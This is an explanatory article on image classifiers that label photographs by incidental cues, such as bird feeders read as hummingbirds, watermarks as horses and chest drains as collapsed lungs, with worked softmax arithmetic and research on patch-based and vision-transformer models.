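# Image classifiers that label a photo by an incidental cue

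## What an image classifier does and what an incidental cue is

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph one label, or class, from a fixed list. The list can have two labels ("cat" and "dog") or many thousands. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their criteria from photographs that people have already labelled, not from written descriptions of each object. Those criteria sometimes include other parts of the scene as well as the object. A network can then give a photograph the label of something that is not in it, because a small or secondary part of the scene counts as evidence for that label.

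An image classifier might label a photo of a person in a jacket "neck brace" or "stethoscope" when the person wears neither. In this invented example, only the edge of the jacket could have prompted the label, because a stiff collar makes a pale band about where a brace would sit, and the lapels run down the chest like the tubes of a stethoscope. Similar cases have been recorded. In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, Warden (2018) recalls handing people a demonstration phone that ran AlexNet, an early and influential network. When they pointed it at their own faces, it returned labels such as "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". For *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues gathered photos for 100 labels, including "neck brace". Each photo lacked the object named by the label, but at least two of four classifiers gave it that label. So something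 other than a brace can prompt the label "neck brace", though this does not show that a collar does.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. These numbers are the network's whole input. The network multiplies and adds them in a long series of layers, each working on the results of the one before, until the last layer but one holds a list of numbers that summarise the picture. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the list has 2,048 entries. Call entry number $j$ for a picture $x$ $\phi_j(x)$. For each label $k$ the final layer has a weight $w_{kj}$ for every entry and a constant $b_k$, and it computes

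$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k.$$

The result, $f_k(x)$, is the raw score of label $k$, called its logit. If an entry has a positive weight for "neck brace", anything in the picture that raises that entry also raises the neck brace logit, whether it is a brace or a shirt collar.

Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a formula called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

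$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}.$$

The largest of these numbers belongs to the winning label, and people usually call it the classifier's confidence. CodeCraft's tutorial *MobileNet Inputs and Outputs* prints values from MobileNet, a 1,000-label network small enough for phones. For one camera image, the logit was 0.73 for "tench", a fish, and 6.55 for "toilet tissue". Softmax converted these to 0.0000087 and 0.0029, so a difference of just under six between the logits became a ratio of more than 300 between the outputs.

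Softmax values depend only on the differences between logits. If 999 labels have a logit of 0 and "neck brace" has a logit of 10, the softmax value for "neck brace" is about 0.96. Subtracting 20 from every logit puts "neck brace" at −10 but leaves its softmax value unchanged. The values for the listed labels always sum to 1, even when the photograph shows none of the listed objects. This design is called a closed label set. As Warden points out, such a network has no way to return "I don't know", and its training includes no examples that would teach it to.

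Training sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers. The training program feeds in a labelled photograph, reads the softmax value $p$ of the correct label and computes a penalty, usually $-\ln p$. The penalty is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. The program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would lower the penalty, moves every weight slightly in that direction and goes on to the next photographs. It passes through the whole collection many times. The label is a single name for the whole picture, and the penalty does not depend on where the object is, so any pattern that makes the label easier to predict can lower the penalty.

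Most research on this problem uses ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs from the web. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 labels with roughly 1,300 training photographs each, and ImageNet-21k has about 21,000 labels. The ImageNet-1k labels include "neck brace", "stethoscope", "oxygen mask", "seat belt" and many animals, but there is no label for an ordinary human face. An ImageNet-1k classifier given a photo of a face must therefore label it as something else.

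### Core features and incidental cues

In photographs labelled "stethoscope", some visual features belong to the instrument and others to the people and rooms around it. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object but is not part of it. Their example of a spurious feature is the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters (labelled "band aid").

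To sort the features that a network uses, the researchers took individual entries from its second-to-last layer and showed crowd workers the five photographs in which each entry was highest, with the responsible regions highlighted. Five workers judged each entry. For one that counts towards "stethoscope", all five said the highlighted region was the object itself, and two mentioned the earpieces or the ends that go in the ears. For one that counts towards "seat belt", all five said the focus was on a separate object, and four named the person's face. This fits Warden's explanation of the demonstration phones, which was that most photographs labelled as masks or seat belts also had faces in them.

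An incidental cue is a part of an image that is not the labelled object but either appears with it in training photographs or looks like part of it. The lapel in the invented example could be both, since it looks a little like tubing and doctors' coats have lapels. It can be hard to tell which explanation applies in recorded cases too. Warden also describes the phone labelling a plate "toilet seat", and attributes this to resemblance, saying that there was no label for plates and a toilet was the nearest white, round thing. However, "plate" is one of the ImageNet labels that Singla and Feizi studied. They found that a standard ResNet-50 relied heavily on food to recognise plates. Its accuracy on 65 plate photographs fell by 32 percentage points when they added slight noise to the food regions. If the phone's network had the same label, it may have mislabelled an empty plate partly because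 there was no food on it.

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish between a cue's presence in photographs and a given network's use of it. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain some feature $s$. The feature is correlated with the class if it often appears with the object ($C_k \cap S$ is not empty) but also appears without it ($S \setminus C_k$ is not empty). For example, a bird feeder often appears with a hummingbird, but not always. A correlated feature becomes a spurious feature when a classifier uses it as evidence for the class. It becomes a harmful spurious feature when it is enough to trigger the label in an image that contains no object of the class.

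Many spurious features never reach the last step. People also use context. A brown shape in a eucalyptus tree is more likely to be a koala than the same shape on a sofa, so a classifier isn't wrong to give the tree some weight. It becomes a problem when the tree alone is enough for the classifier to label the photo "koala".

Neuhaus and colleagues concede that spurious features are difficult to define properly, and people also struggle to apply a definition consistently. In Singla and Feizi's data, four features for the label "groom" highlight much the same thing in much the same photographs, but crowd workers labelled three of them spurious and one core by majority vote. Three of the votes were three to two, and the other was four to one. Clothing is hard to classify for this label because a wedding suit is part of the definition of a groom only in some countries. A developer who writes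 as abidlabs found, in *What Inception Net Doesn't See*, that the network Inception recognised grooms in Western dress quite well but missed grooms in Pakistani or Indian dress.

In an extreme case from medical imaging, the training images offer no way to separate the object from the cue. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) considers a classifier meant to detect pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) on chest X-rays, where every positive training case also has a chest drain, a tube inserted as treatment. A network that detects the drain gets all of those cases right. In the paper, AI agents rate each of the network's features from 0 (clear evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly spurious), with 5 reserved for ambiguous features. A graded scale seems to fit an ambiguous cue like the groom's suit better than a yes-or-no vote.

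Reliance on a cue can also make a classifier miss an object that is present. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) reports a network that had in effect learned "human face wearing sunglasses" instead of "sunglass". It failed when the glasses appeared without a visible face. The same network had difficulty with empty soup bowls. Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of harm covers labels given to images that lack the object, not these misses.

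### Two kinds of harm

Neuhaus and colleagues use the term "spurious class extension" for cases where a classifier gives an object's label to images that show only the cue. The classifier should return "hummingbird" only on $C_k$, the images of hummingbirds, but it returns the label on $C_k \cup S$, where $S$ includes images of feeders with no bird. They show ten such feeder photographs, and four different classifiers labelled all ten "hummingbird". The network they had used to find the cue gave that label with a confidence between 0.78 and 0.94. Similarly, graffiti on a wall was labelled "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves were labelled "koala". The jacket photograph would be another example.

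Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch a class extension. A test set for ImageNet-1k consists of photographs of the 1,000 labelled things, so it will seldom include a feeder without a hummingbird. The classifier can therefore score well on the test and still mislabel empty feeders in use.

In the other kind, two labels share a cue, which Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious shared feature. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fountains and fireboats, the vessels that pump water onto fires. More of the training photographs with a jet are labeled "fireboat" than "fountain", so the classifier associates jets with fireboats and mislabels many fountains that have them. These errors do lower the test score, because "fountain" is itself a label and its test photographs include jets.

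On ten photographs with a water jet and no fireboat, their network's confidence in "fireboat" ranged from 0.53 to 0.84. On five randomly drawn training photographs of fireboats, it was above 0.8 for three and only 0.12 and 0.02 for the other two. The network was therefore more confident on all ten photographs without a fireboat than on two of the five with one. The comparison is little evidence of how often the error happens, because the ten were picked for being misclassified and this network is a weak one that labels 57% of ImageNet test photographs correctly.

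One cue can do both kinds of harm. Some of the feeder photographs show bees, and "bee" is an ImageNet label, yet the classifiers still returned "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that this is because parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers, which accompany both bees and hummingbirds. The feeder leads classifiers to apply the hummingbird label to scenes without birds, including some where another label would have been right. A collar would have to do the same if the labels included one for the jacket.

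### Altered images and wrong test labels

Classifiers also fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them. An attacker computes a faint pattern of pixel changes, often invisible to a person, that pushes the network towards a chosen label. An incidental cue can mislead a classifier without any attack. The photographs of empty feeders came from OpenImages, a public collection of nine million pictures, and from the photo site Flickr, and nobody had edited them to deceive a network.

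Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues with a method related to adversarial examples. They started from a plain grey image and changed it step by step to raise one component of a label's logit. With an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, as in an adversarial example, but with a network trained to withstand adversarial changes it produces recognisable shapes. For one component of "hummingbird", the shape was a feeder with no bird. Three ordinary networks then labelled real photographs of feeders without birds "hummingbird", which suggests that the cue comes from the training photographs more than from any one network.

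Some apparent errors come from flaws in the test set. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label even when it shows several objects on the label list, so a classifier that returns "stethoscope" for a doctor at a desk may be marked wrong because the official label is "desk". *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) manually reviewed the errors that strong models still made on ImageNet and sorted them into major mistakes, minor mistakes, predictions that were in fact correct, and photographs with a faulty image or label. In most of the faulty cases, the model had correctly labelled a photograph whose official label was wrong. The label list also causes some confusion because it has separate entries for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". An error counts as caused by an incidental cue only if the predicted object is absent from the photograph.

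A cue-driven answer can also count as correct on a test set. Networks crop photographs before processing them, and Neuhaus and colleagues found that the crop often leaves out the object for labels such as "puck" and "balance beam". A classifier that returns "puck" for a picture of ice hockey players with no puck has relied on the players and the rink, but its answer still matches the label.

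## Documented cases

To show that a particular cue caused a label, someone has to change the cue and run the classifier again. Researchers did this with copyright tags on photographs of horses and with the padding around photographs of aeroplanes, and journalists did it with a photograph of a hand holding a thermometer. For the markers on bone X-rays, researchers instead trained separate networks on images with and without the markers. In most of the other cases below, someone noticed a wrong label, looked at the picture and guessed the cause. Other evidence supports some of these guesses, but the cases are little help in estimating how often such errors happen, because people tend to write down the striking ones.

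### Objects with no label of their own

Warden demonstrated AlexNet on a phone at the company Jetpac, but the demonstrations went wrong when people pointed the phone at things that were not on the model's list of labels. Answers such as "oxygen mask" for a bare face made it hard to convince anyone that AlexNet was a big advance. In 2018 the Plant Village team, which was developing a mobile app to detect plant diseases, asked Warden about a similar problem. The app worked well on leaves, but it labelled a computer keyboard as a damaged crop.

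Warden blames the closed label set, since the app had no label for keyboards. This explains why the keyboard got a plant label, but not why it got that particular one. Warden doesn't name a feature of the keyboard that might have led to that label, and reports no test with an altered picture.

A classifier with a fixed set of labels can favor some of them even when an image shows almost nothing. In an article for the programming journal Codewords, Julia Evans gave a completely black image to GoogLeNet, a network that won several categories of the 2014 ImageNet competition. It returned "velvet" with a softmax value of 27% and "paper towel" with 4%. An even spread over 1,000 labels would have given each 0.1%. The image looks a little like dark velvet but has no obvious resemblance to a paper towel.

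Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, deliberately collected errors of this kind. From the larger ImageNet collection, they took photographs of things that have no label in ImageNet-1k, such as verdigris, the green crust on old copper. They ran a ResNet-50 on the photographs, kept those it labelled with high confidence, and selected 2,000 clear images by hand. Some of the objects closely resembled a listed one. For example, ImageNet-1k has a label for triceratops but not for *Tyrannosaurus rex*. The collection shows that there are many confident errors on unlisted objects, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers discarded the photographs on which the network's confidence was low.

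### Objects that usually appear together

Warden also pointed to the faces in photographs of oxygen masks, because a missing label alone does not explain why a face got "oxygen mask" rather than "teapot". In *Inceptionism*, Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) reported a similar pairing when they made a network generate pictures. They started with random noise and gradually changed it to raise the network's score for a chosen label, while requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in real photographs. For "dumbbell", this produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

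The procedure favours whatever raises the score, so the arms are fairly good evidence that arms raised the network's score for "dumbbell", but they aren't evidence that it would give that label to a photograph of someone with empty hands. Unlike Neuhaus and colleagues, Mordvintsev and colleagues don't report checking their cue on real photographs.

A photograph can contain both a background cue and an object on the label list. Hendrycks and colleagues built a second collection, ImageNet-A, from photographs that show a listed object but that a classifier gets wrong. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and removed every one that a pair of ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly or for which they gave the right label more than 15% confidence, leaving 8,925. They cut these to a shortlist of 1,452 so that no single type of mistake would dominate, and chose 80 by hand. The whole collection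 has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used to choose the photographs, labelled only about 2% of them correctly, so the errors carry over to other networks. Ordinary classifiers reach about 90% on normal photographs of the same objects.

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues listed some associations that they thought caused classifiers' errors. Classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with the white-headed capuchin monkey. These explanations are plausible, and the correct label was available each time, so a missing label can't explain the errors. But the evidence comes from viewing photographs and, for some of them, saliency maps, which mark the regions that influenced a prediction according to an explanation method. The researchers did not remove the snow from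 a photograph to check whether the classifier still predicted "shovel".

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier that uses Fisher vectors, which are summaries of small grey-scale patches. Both learned 20 labels from PASCAL VOC, a collection of web photographs. On photographs of boats, the network's saliency maps mostly followed the outline of the boat, while the older classifier's maps marked the water at the bottom of the picture. The researchers then tested both classifiers on a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The network's map still showed evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck. The older classifier's map showed strong evidence against "boat", and it labelled the photograph "aeroplane". This is only one photograph, and a wreck is unusual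 in other ways besides the lack of water. However, the older classifier's maps for "boat" marked water in almost all the photographs in the collection, so it does seem to have relied on water to identify boats.

### Things that look like part of the object

The "most amusing" error Evans came across was GoogLeNet labeling the Queen of England's hat "shower cap". Evans offers it more as a joke than a finding, and did not cover the hat or crop the photograph to check what caused the label. The natural explanation is that the hat looked like a shower cap, but the label might also have depended on the face below it, since photographs of shower caps presumably show people wearing them.

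The University of Tokyo's *ILSVRC2010 annotation results #8001-#9000* lists a classifier's five best guesses for photographs from the 2010 ImageNet competition, next to the official label. Among several hundred of these photographs, no garment had a medical device as its first guess, so none matches the introduction's example of a jacket whose collar is read as a neck brace. "Sling" came fourth for a bathrobe, "oxygen mask" fourth for a bonnet and "crutch" fifth for an academic gown. Such low guesses mean little in this listing, because "cap opener" and "spider orchid" both appear among the guesses for a leopard, a metronome and a pair of jeans.

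Errors in the opposite direction, where a device is labelled as clothing, are easier to find. The classifier's first guess for a photograph of an oxygen mask was "military uniform". For a seat belt, four of its five guesses were fancy dress, a feather boa, pyjamas and a kimono. The classifier may have labelled the clothes of the person in the photograph, in which case "military uniform" could correctly describe something in the picture. abidlabs also reports that Inception did not return "mask" or "gas mask" for ordinary surgical masks, although both labels were on its list. These cases make confusion between clothes and devices more believable, but in none of them was a collar labelled as a brace.

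abidlabs also found that Inception labelled geese in the sky as warplanes. The collection includes only photographs whose correct label was on the network's list, so a missing label is not the reason. Two explanations remain. The birds may look like aircraft in outline, or the sky may count towards "warplane" whatever is flying in it. There is some support for the second from Lapuschkin and colleagues, whose Fisher vector classifier drew on the sky in the upper part of a picture for "aeroplane". Running the network on the same sky without geese, and on the same geese over a field, would help to separate the two. abidlabs reports neither test.

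Hendrycks and colleagues describe several cases in which classifiers applied an object's label to things that share one visual property with it. The classifiers applied "sundial" to metal surfaces, "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders) to thin radiating lines, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators. Other errors are less easily explained. In photographs of a swimming alligator, the predictions changed erratically from one frame to the next and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", which have no obvious cue in common.

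### A thermometer labelled "gun"

In April 2020, Google's image-labelling service, Google Vision Cloud, returned the label "gun" for a photograph of a dark-skinned person holding a hand-held thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar photograph of a light-skinned person. The photographs differed in more than skin colour, so the comparison could not show what had caused the different labels. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes a better-controlled test, in which the service returned "gun" for a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer and "monocular" for the same photograph with a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand.

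AlgorithmWatch suggests two causes. Hand-held thermometers were specialist equipment before the pandemic, so training collections contained very few pictures of them. Dark-skinned people also probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training photographs, which would make the classifier more likely to apply violence-related labels to photos of them. The article gives no figures for this second claim. Checking it would mean examining Google's training photographs.

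Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result unacceptable and apologised. Frey said the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and had seen no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. Google adjusted the service's confidence scores, and by 6 April it no longer returned "gun" for the photograph. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher on bias in automated systems at Delft University of Technology, tried several images and concluded that the mislabelling might be an inaccuracy without a statistical bias.

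In the overlay test, changing the hand changed the label of this one photograph. Balayn's caution is still reasonable, because showing a general effect of skin colour would take many pairs of photographs. The new label, "monocular", was also wrong, as one would expect if the service had no good label for the thermometer. Google's adjustment might have a similar limit, because changing confidence scores can stop a service from returning "gun" too readily without changing which parts of a picture count as evidence for a gun. This matters for the weapon detectors in some American schools, which AlgorithmWatch says are mostly similar systems.

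### Marks from the source of the pictures

The photographs in the PASCAL VOC dataset came from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that those of horses very often carried a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a tag at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse photographs. For these photographs, the saliency maps of their Fisher vector classifier were concentrated on the tag, with little weight on the horse.

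When the researchers cut the tag out of a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car "horse". This is the best-established case here. The tag also meets Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of a harmful spurious feature, because it triggered the label in a picture with no horse. The meadow may have helped a little, since horses often stand in meadows, but the classifier had rejected "horse" for the same picture without the tag. The classifier had a separate detector for each of its 20 labels, so a closed label set did not force it to choose "horse".

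The horse tag did not affect the neural network in the comparison. However, the two classifiers had almost the same average precision (a summary of how well a detector ranks true examples above the rest) for horses on the standard test photographs, at 80.5% for the older one and 81.6% for the network. The test photographs carried the same tags as the training photographs, so relying on the tags did not lower the older classifier's score. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

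One network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' program padded each oblong photograph by repeating the pixels along its border. In aeroplane photographs the border was usually plain blue sky, so the padding formed a plain blue band, which the network learned to count towards "aeroplane". The researchers missed this when they looked through saliency maps for all 20 labels, and found it only with a program that grouped similar maps. Changing the padding method had a strong effect on the network's output, which confirmed that it was using the band.

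Technologists place small markers on X-rays to show left or right, often with their initials. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes an experiment by Paul Yi and colleagues, who used 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands to train three networks to tell normal images from abnormal ones. The first network was trained on the original images, the second on images with the markers covered by a black box, and the third on only the markers. A radiologist then examined saliency maps for 500 test images. The first network focused on the markers in 89% of the images, while the second focused on bones and other anatomy in 91%.

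The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random abnormal image above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The network with only the markers reached 0.638, so the markers carried some information about which images were abnormal. Covering them raised the AUC from 0.844 to 0.857. This gain is small given how much the saliency maps shifted, which suggests that a map can show where a network's evidence lies without showing how much its accuracy depends on it. Unlike in the horse test, the researchers trained a new network on the covered images instead of covering the markers for the old one. Health Imaging's *X-ray markers may skew AI's ability to interpret extremity radiographs* reports that the researchers concluded such networks often use the markers to make predictions indirectly.

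### A chest drain read as a collapsed lung

A network that reads chest X-rays can take a medical device as a sign of disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that it missed had no chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then marked which of the test cases had drains. The network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure stayed high because about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. Patients without drains most need a correct diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

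Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared different patients and did not edit drains out of images, so something else about the treated cases might have made them easier to recognise. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks gave higher softmax values for collapsed lung when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition. A larger or clearer collapse cannot explain the higher values in patients who had none.

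*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in the same public collection came from written radiology reports, without a check of each image, and that some images taken after treatment are still labeled positive. A network could therefore get credit for "collapsed lung" on an image where the drain is the clearest remaining sign. To avoid this problem, the study repeated its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung. It tested newer models that combine images with text and found that good average scores hid failures on particular diagnoses. The failures depended on the diagnosis, not on a visual subgroup such as patients with drains, so they are not another case of the drain acting as a cue.

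Hospitals may miss such cues if they rely on the standard check. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this check divides test images by facts already in the patient records, and misses problems that depend on something nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could compare patients with and without drains only after a radiologist had reviewed the test images and marked which ones showed drains.

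## How a small region can decide the label

A copyright tag or a chest drain takes up little of an image, but it can affect the label more than everything else in the image because of how the network adds up evidence.

### A logit as an average over places

Most of the networks described so far, including ResNet-50, are convolutional. Their basic part is a filter, a small block of weights that might cover three pixels by three. The network places the filter over one spot in the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight at that position and adds the products. It repeats this across the picture to produce a grid of results. One filter might give high values wherever a pale area meets a dark one along a slanting line, as at the edge of a collar. Later layers apply new filters to the results of earlier ones, so their values depend on larger areas of the picture and can respond to more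 complicated shapes. Some layers also skip positions, which makes the grid coarser.

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size, ResNet-50 ends up with a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds 2,048 numbers. The network averages each number over the grid, which gives the list of 2,048 entries that the final layer uses. If $h_j(u)$ is number $j$ in cell $u$, then

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_u h_j(u).$$

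Putting this into the formula for the logit and changing the order of the sums gives

$$f_k(x) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_u c_k(u) + b_k, \qquad c_k(u) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,h_j(u).$$

Here $c_k(u)$ is the contribution of cell $u$ to label $k$, so the logit is the average of 49 contributions plus a constant. A few very large contributions can make the average high even if all the other cells contribute nothing. Rearranging the 49 contributions among the cells would not change the logit.

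### Classifying from patches alone

In an ordinary network, each cell's numbers depend on a large part of the picture, so a contribution from the cell over a collar may partly depend on the face above it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, avoided this by replacing most of the three-by-three filters in ResNet-50 with filters that cover a single position, so that each list of 2,048 numbers depends on only one small square of the picture. Their network, BagNet, computes a score for every label from each square separately, averages the scores over all the squares and applies softmax. It has no information about how the squares fit together, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

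The researchers measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five with the highest scores. BagNet reached 80.5%, roughly the same as AlexNet, using squares of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the picture's area. It reached 87.6% using squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the area. Methods from before deep learning that also counted local features had reached 75% at most. Small patches therefore contain enough evidence to classify most ImageNet photographs correctly by this measure, without any information about overall shape.

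Because BagNet scores each square separately, Brendel and Bethge could find the squares that gave the most evidence for a label. For "tench", a fish that people tend to hold up like a trophy, these squares often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. For "groom", they mainly showed the place where the suit meets the neck, which also appears in photographs with many other labels. BagNet and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, both mislabelled a photograph of a thimble, some patches of which look like a gas mask on their own. Backgrounds mattered less than one might expect. For instance, BagNet largely ignored the forest around a deer.

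Brendel and Bethge designed BagNet to classify images from patches, so its accuracy does not prove that ordinary networks do the same. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge covered several parts of a picture one at a time, added up the changes in the logit, and compared the total with the change from covering all the parts at once. For BagNet, these two changes must be equal if the parts are far enough apart. They were nearly equal for VGG-16, which showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

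They also used BagNet's scores to select the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the picture, and covered them. When the scores came from the 17-pixel BagNet, the leading label's average probability after covering was 0.15 for VGG-16 and 0.37 for the much deeper ResNet-152. In all four networks they tested, the probability was lower than when they covered squares selected with any of four standard explanation methods, even though those methods had full access to the network. Ordinary networks thus seem to rely on many of the same small regions as BagNet, but the deeper ones depend on them less.

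### The jacket in numbers

Suppose that four of the 49 cells lie over the edge of the jacket's collar. Each contributes 98 to "neck brace", the other 45 contribute nothing, and the constant is zero. The logit is then

$$\frac{4 \times 98 + 45 \times 0}{49} = 8.$$

If the other 999 labels all have a logit of 0, the softmax value for "neck brace" is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 999} \approx \frac{2981}{3980} \approx 0.75.$$

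About 8% of the cells have produced a confidence of 75%. Now suppose that the list also has a label for "person", with a logit of 10. The value for "neck brace" becomes

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 999 + e^{10}} \approx \frac{2981}{26006} \approx 0.11,$$

and "person" wins with about 85%. The evidence from the collar is exactly the same as before.

The weak labels matter too, because there are so many of them. Without "person", lowering the other 999 logits from 0 to −2 would raise "neck brace" from 75% to 96%, and raising them to 2 would lower it to 29%. Evidence against a brace elsewhere in the picture would also lower its score. If each of the other 45 cells contributed −2 to "neck brace" and the other logits stayed at 0, its logit would fall to about 6.2 and its softmax value to 32%.

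Four cells with such large contributions are an extreme case. Forty cells contributing 9.8 each would give the same logit, and BagNet usually seems closer to this. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each square's score with one if it was above a threshold and zero if it was below, the 33-pixel BagNet's top-5 accuracy came within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original for some thresholds. The model therefore doesn't need a few exceptionally strong squares for most of its correct answers, though such squares could still cause some of its errors.

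### Rivals and the closed label set

Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, describe the same effect of low-scoring competing labels in "fooling" images, which are generated to get a high score for a chosen label. In many of these images, large groups of other labels had very low scores. Bendale and Boult suggest that this is because lowering those scores shrinks the softmax denominator, which raises the chosen label's softmax value.

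A closed label set can omit the strongest competing label. As with the bare faces labelled "oxygen mask", ImageNet-1k has no general label for the person in the jacket photograph, so "neck brace" only needs to score higher than labels that are mostly unrelated to the picture.

The winning label does not need much evidence either. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of rocks that a network labelled "baseball" with a softmax value of only 0.15. A developer could reject all answers below some cut-off, and they found that this helps somewhat. However, only a small fraction of unfamiliar images had the uniformly low values that would make a cut-off reliable. In the jacket example, a cut-off of 50% would reject "neck brace" at 29% but accept it at 75% or 96%. (How well such percentages match the chance of being right is a question of calibration.)

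A developer can also add an "other" label, which can cover unlisted objects that the developer has collected pictures of. But as Bendale and Boult point out, no one can train a network on examples of every possible unknown object. A plant app with an "other" label might learn to reject keyboards and still label a shoe as a diseased leaf.

### How few pixels can be enough

BagNet's squares are small, but there are many of them and together they cover the whole picture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested how much of a picture a network needs to label it. They started with a whole photograph and masked one pixel at a time, replacing it with the average value over all images. At each step they chose the pixel whose masking least reduced the network's confidence in its original label. The order of masking ranked the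 pixels by importance, and they used this ranking to find a minimal set that kept the confidence above a threshold.

They first used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, 32 pixels on each side, with ten labels. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough for 99% confidence. When the researchers kept only the most important 5% of each test picture, about 51 pixels, a small network called ResNet20 labelled 92.48% correctly, compared with 92.52% for the whole pictures. It was slightly more confident on the masked pictures. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing.

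Four people then tried to label 100 of these pictures with only the selected 5% of pixels visible. They got 19.2% right on average, compared with roughly 94% for people looking at whole CIFAR-10 pictures. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network labels a picture with high confidence based on pixels that mean nothing to a person.

Masking one pixel at a time would take too long for ImageNet photographs, so the researchers used calculus to estimate the importance of all the pixels at once and masked them in groups. Inception v3, a later version of the Inception network, needed an average of 9.14% of a picture's pixels to give its label with at least 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the labelled object. In one photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In one of a giant panda they included bamboo, and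 in one of a traffic light they were in the sky.

This shows which pixels are enough, but not which ones the network relies on when it has the whole photograph. A picture can contain several sets that are each enough, and two search methods found sets in different places on CIFAR-10 images. The sets also depend heavily on the particular network. One copy of ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8% of its own sets containing 5% of an image's pixels, but a second copy, trained from a different random start, correctly labelled only 25.8% of the same sets.

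Carter and colleagues argue that the 5% sets are nevertheless real patterns in the photographs. They trained new networks only on these sets, and the networks were about as accurate on test pictures reduced in the same way as ordinary networks are on whole pictures. This is good evidence that the selected pixels contain enough information to predict the label. It is less clear how much of that information comes from the photographs, because the pixels in each test picture were selected to support the first network's answer, and the selection itself could reveal information about that answer.

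The sets are scattered pixels, not recognisable objects, so they are not incidental cues in the way that a collar or a bird feeder is. On CIFAR-10, the sets for wrong labels tended to be smaller than those for correct ones at every confidence threshold. This is surprising because the networks were less confident in their wrong answers and should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold.

### Vision transformers and cues that spread

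Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which combine evidence differently. A standard one, ViT-B/16, cuts a picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds one more token, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. Each of the network's 12 blocks updates every token with a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, and the weights depend on what the tokens contain. The final layer uses only the class token.

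In a transformer, how much a collar adds to the logit depends on the rest of the picture from the first block onwards, so the logit is not an average of separate contributions from different parts of the image. A small region can still decide the label, for example if most of the information in the class token comes from that region.

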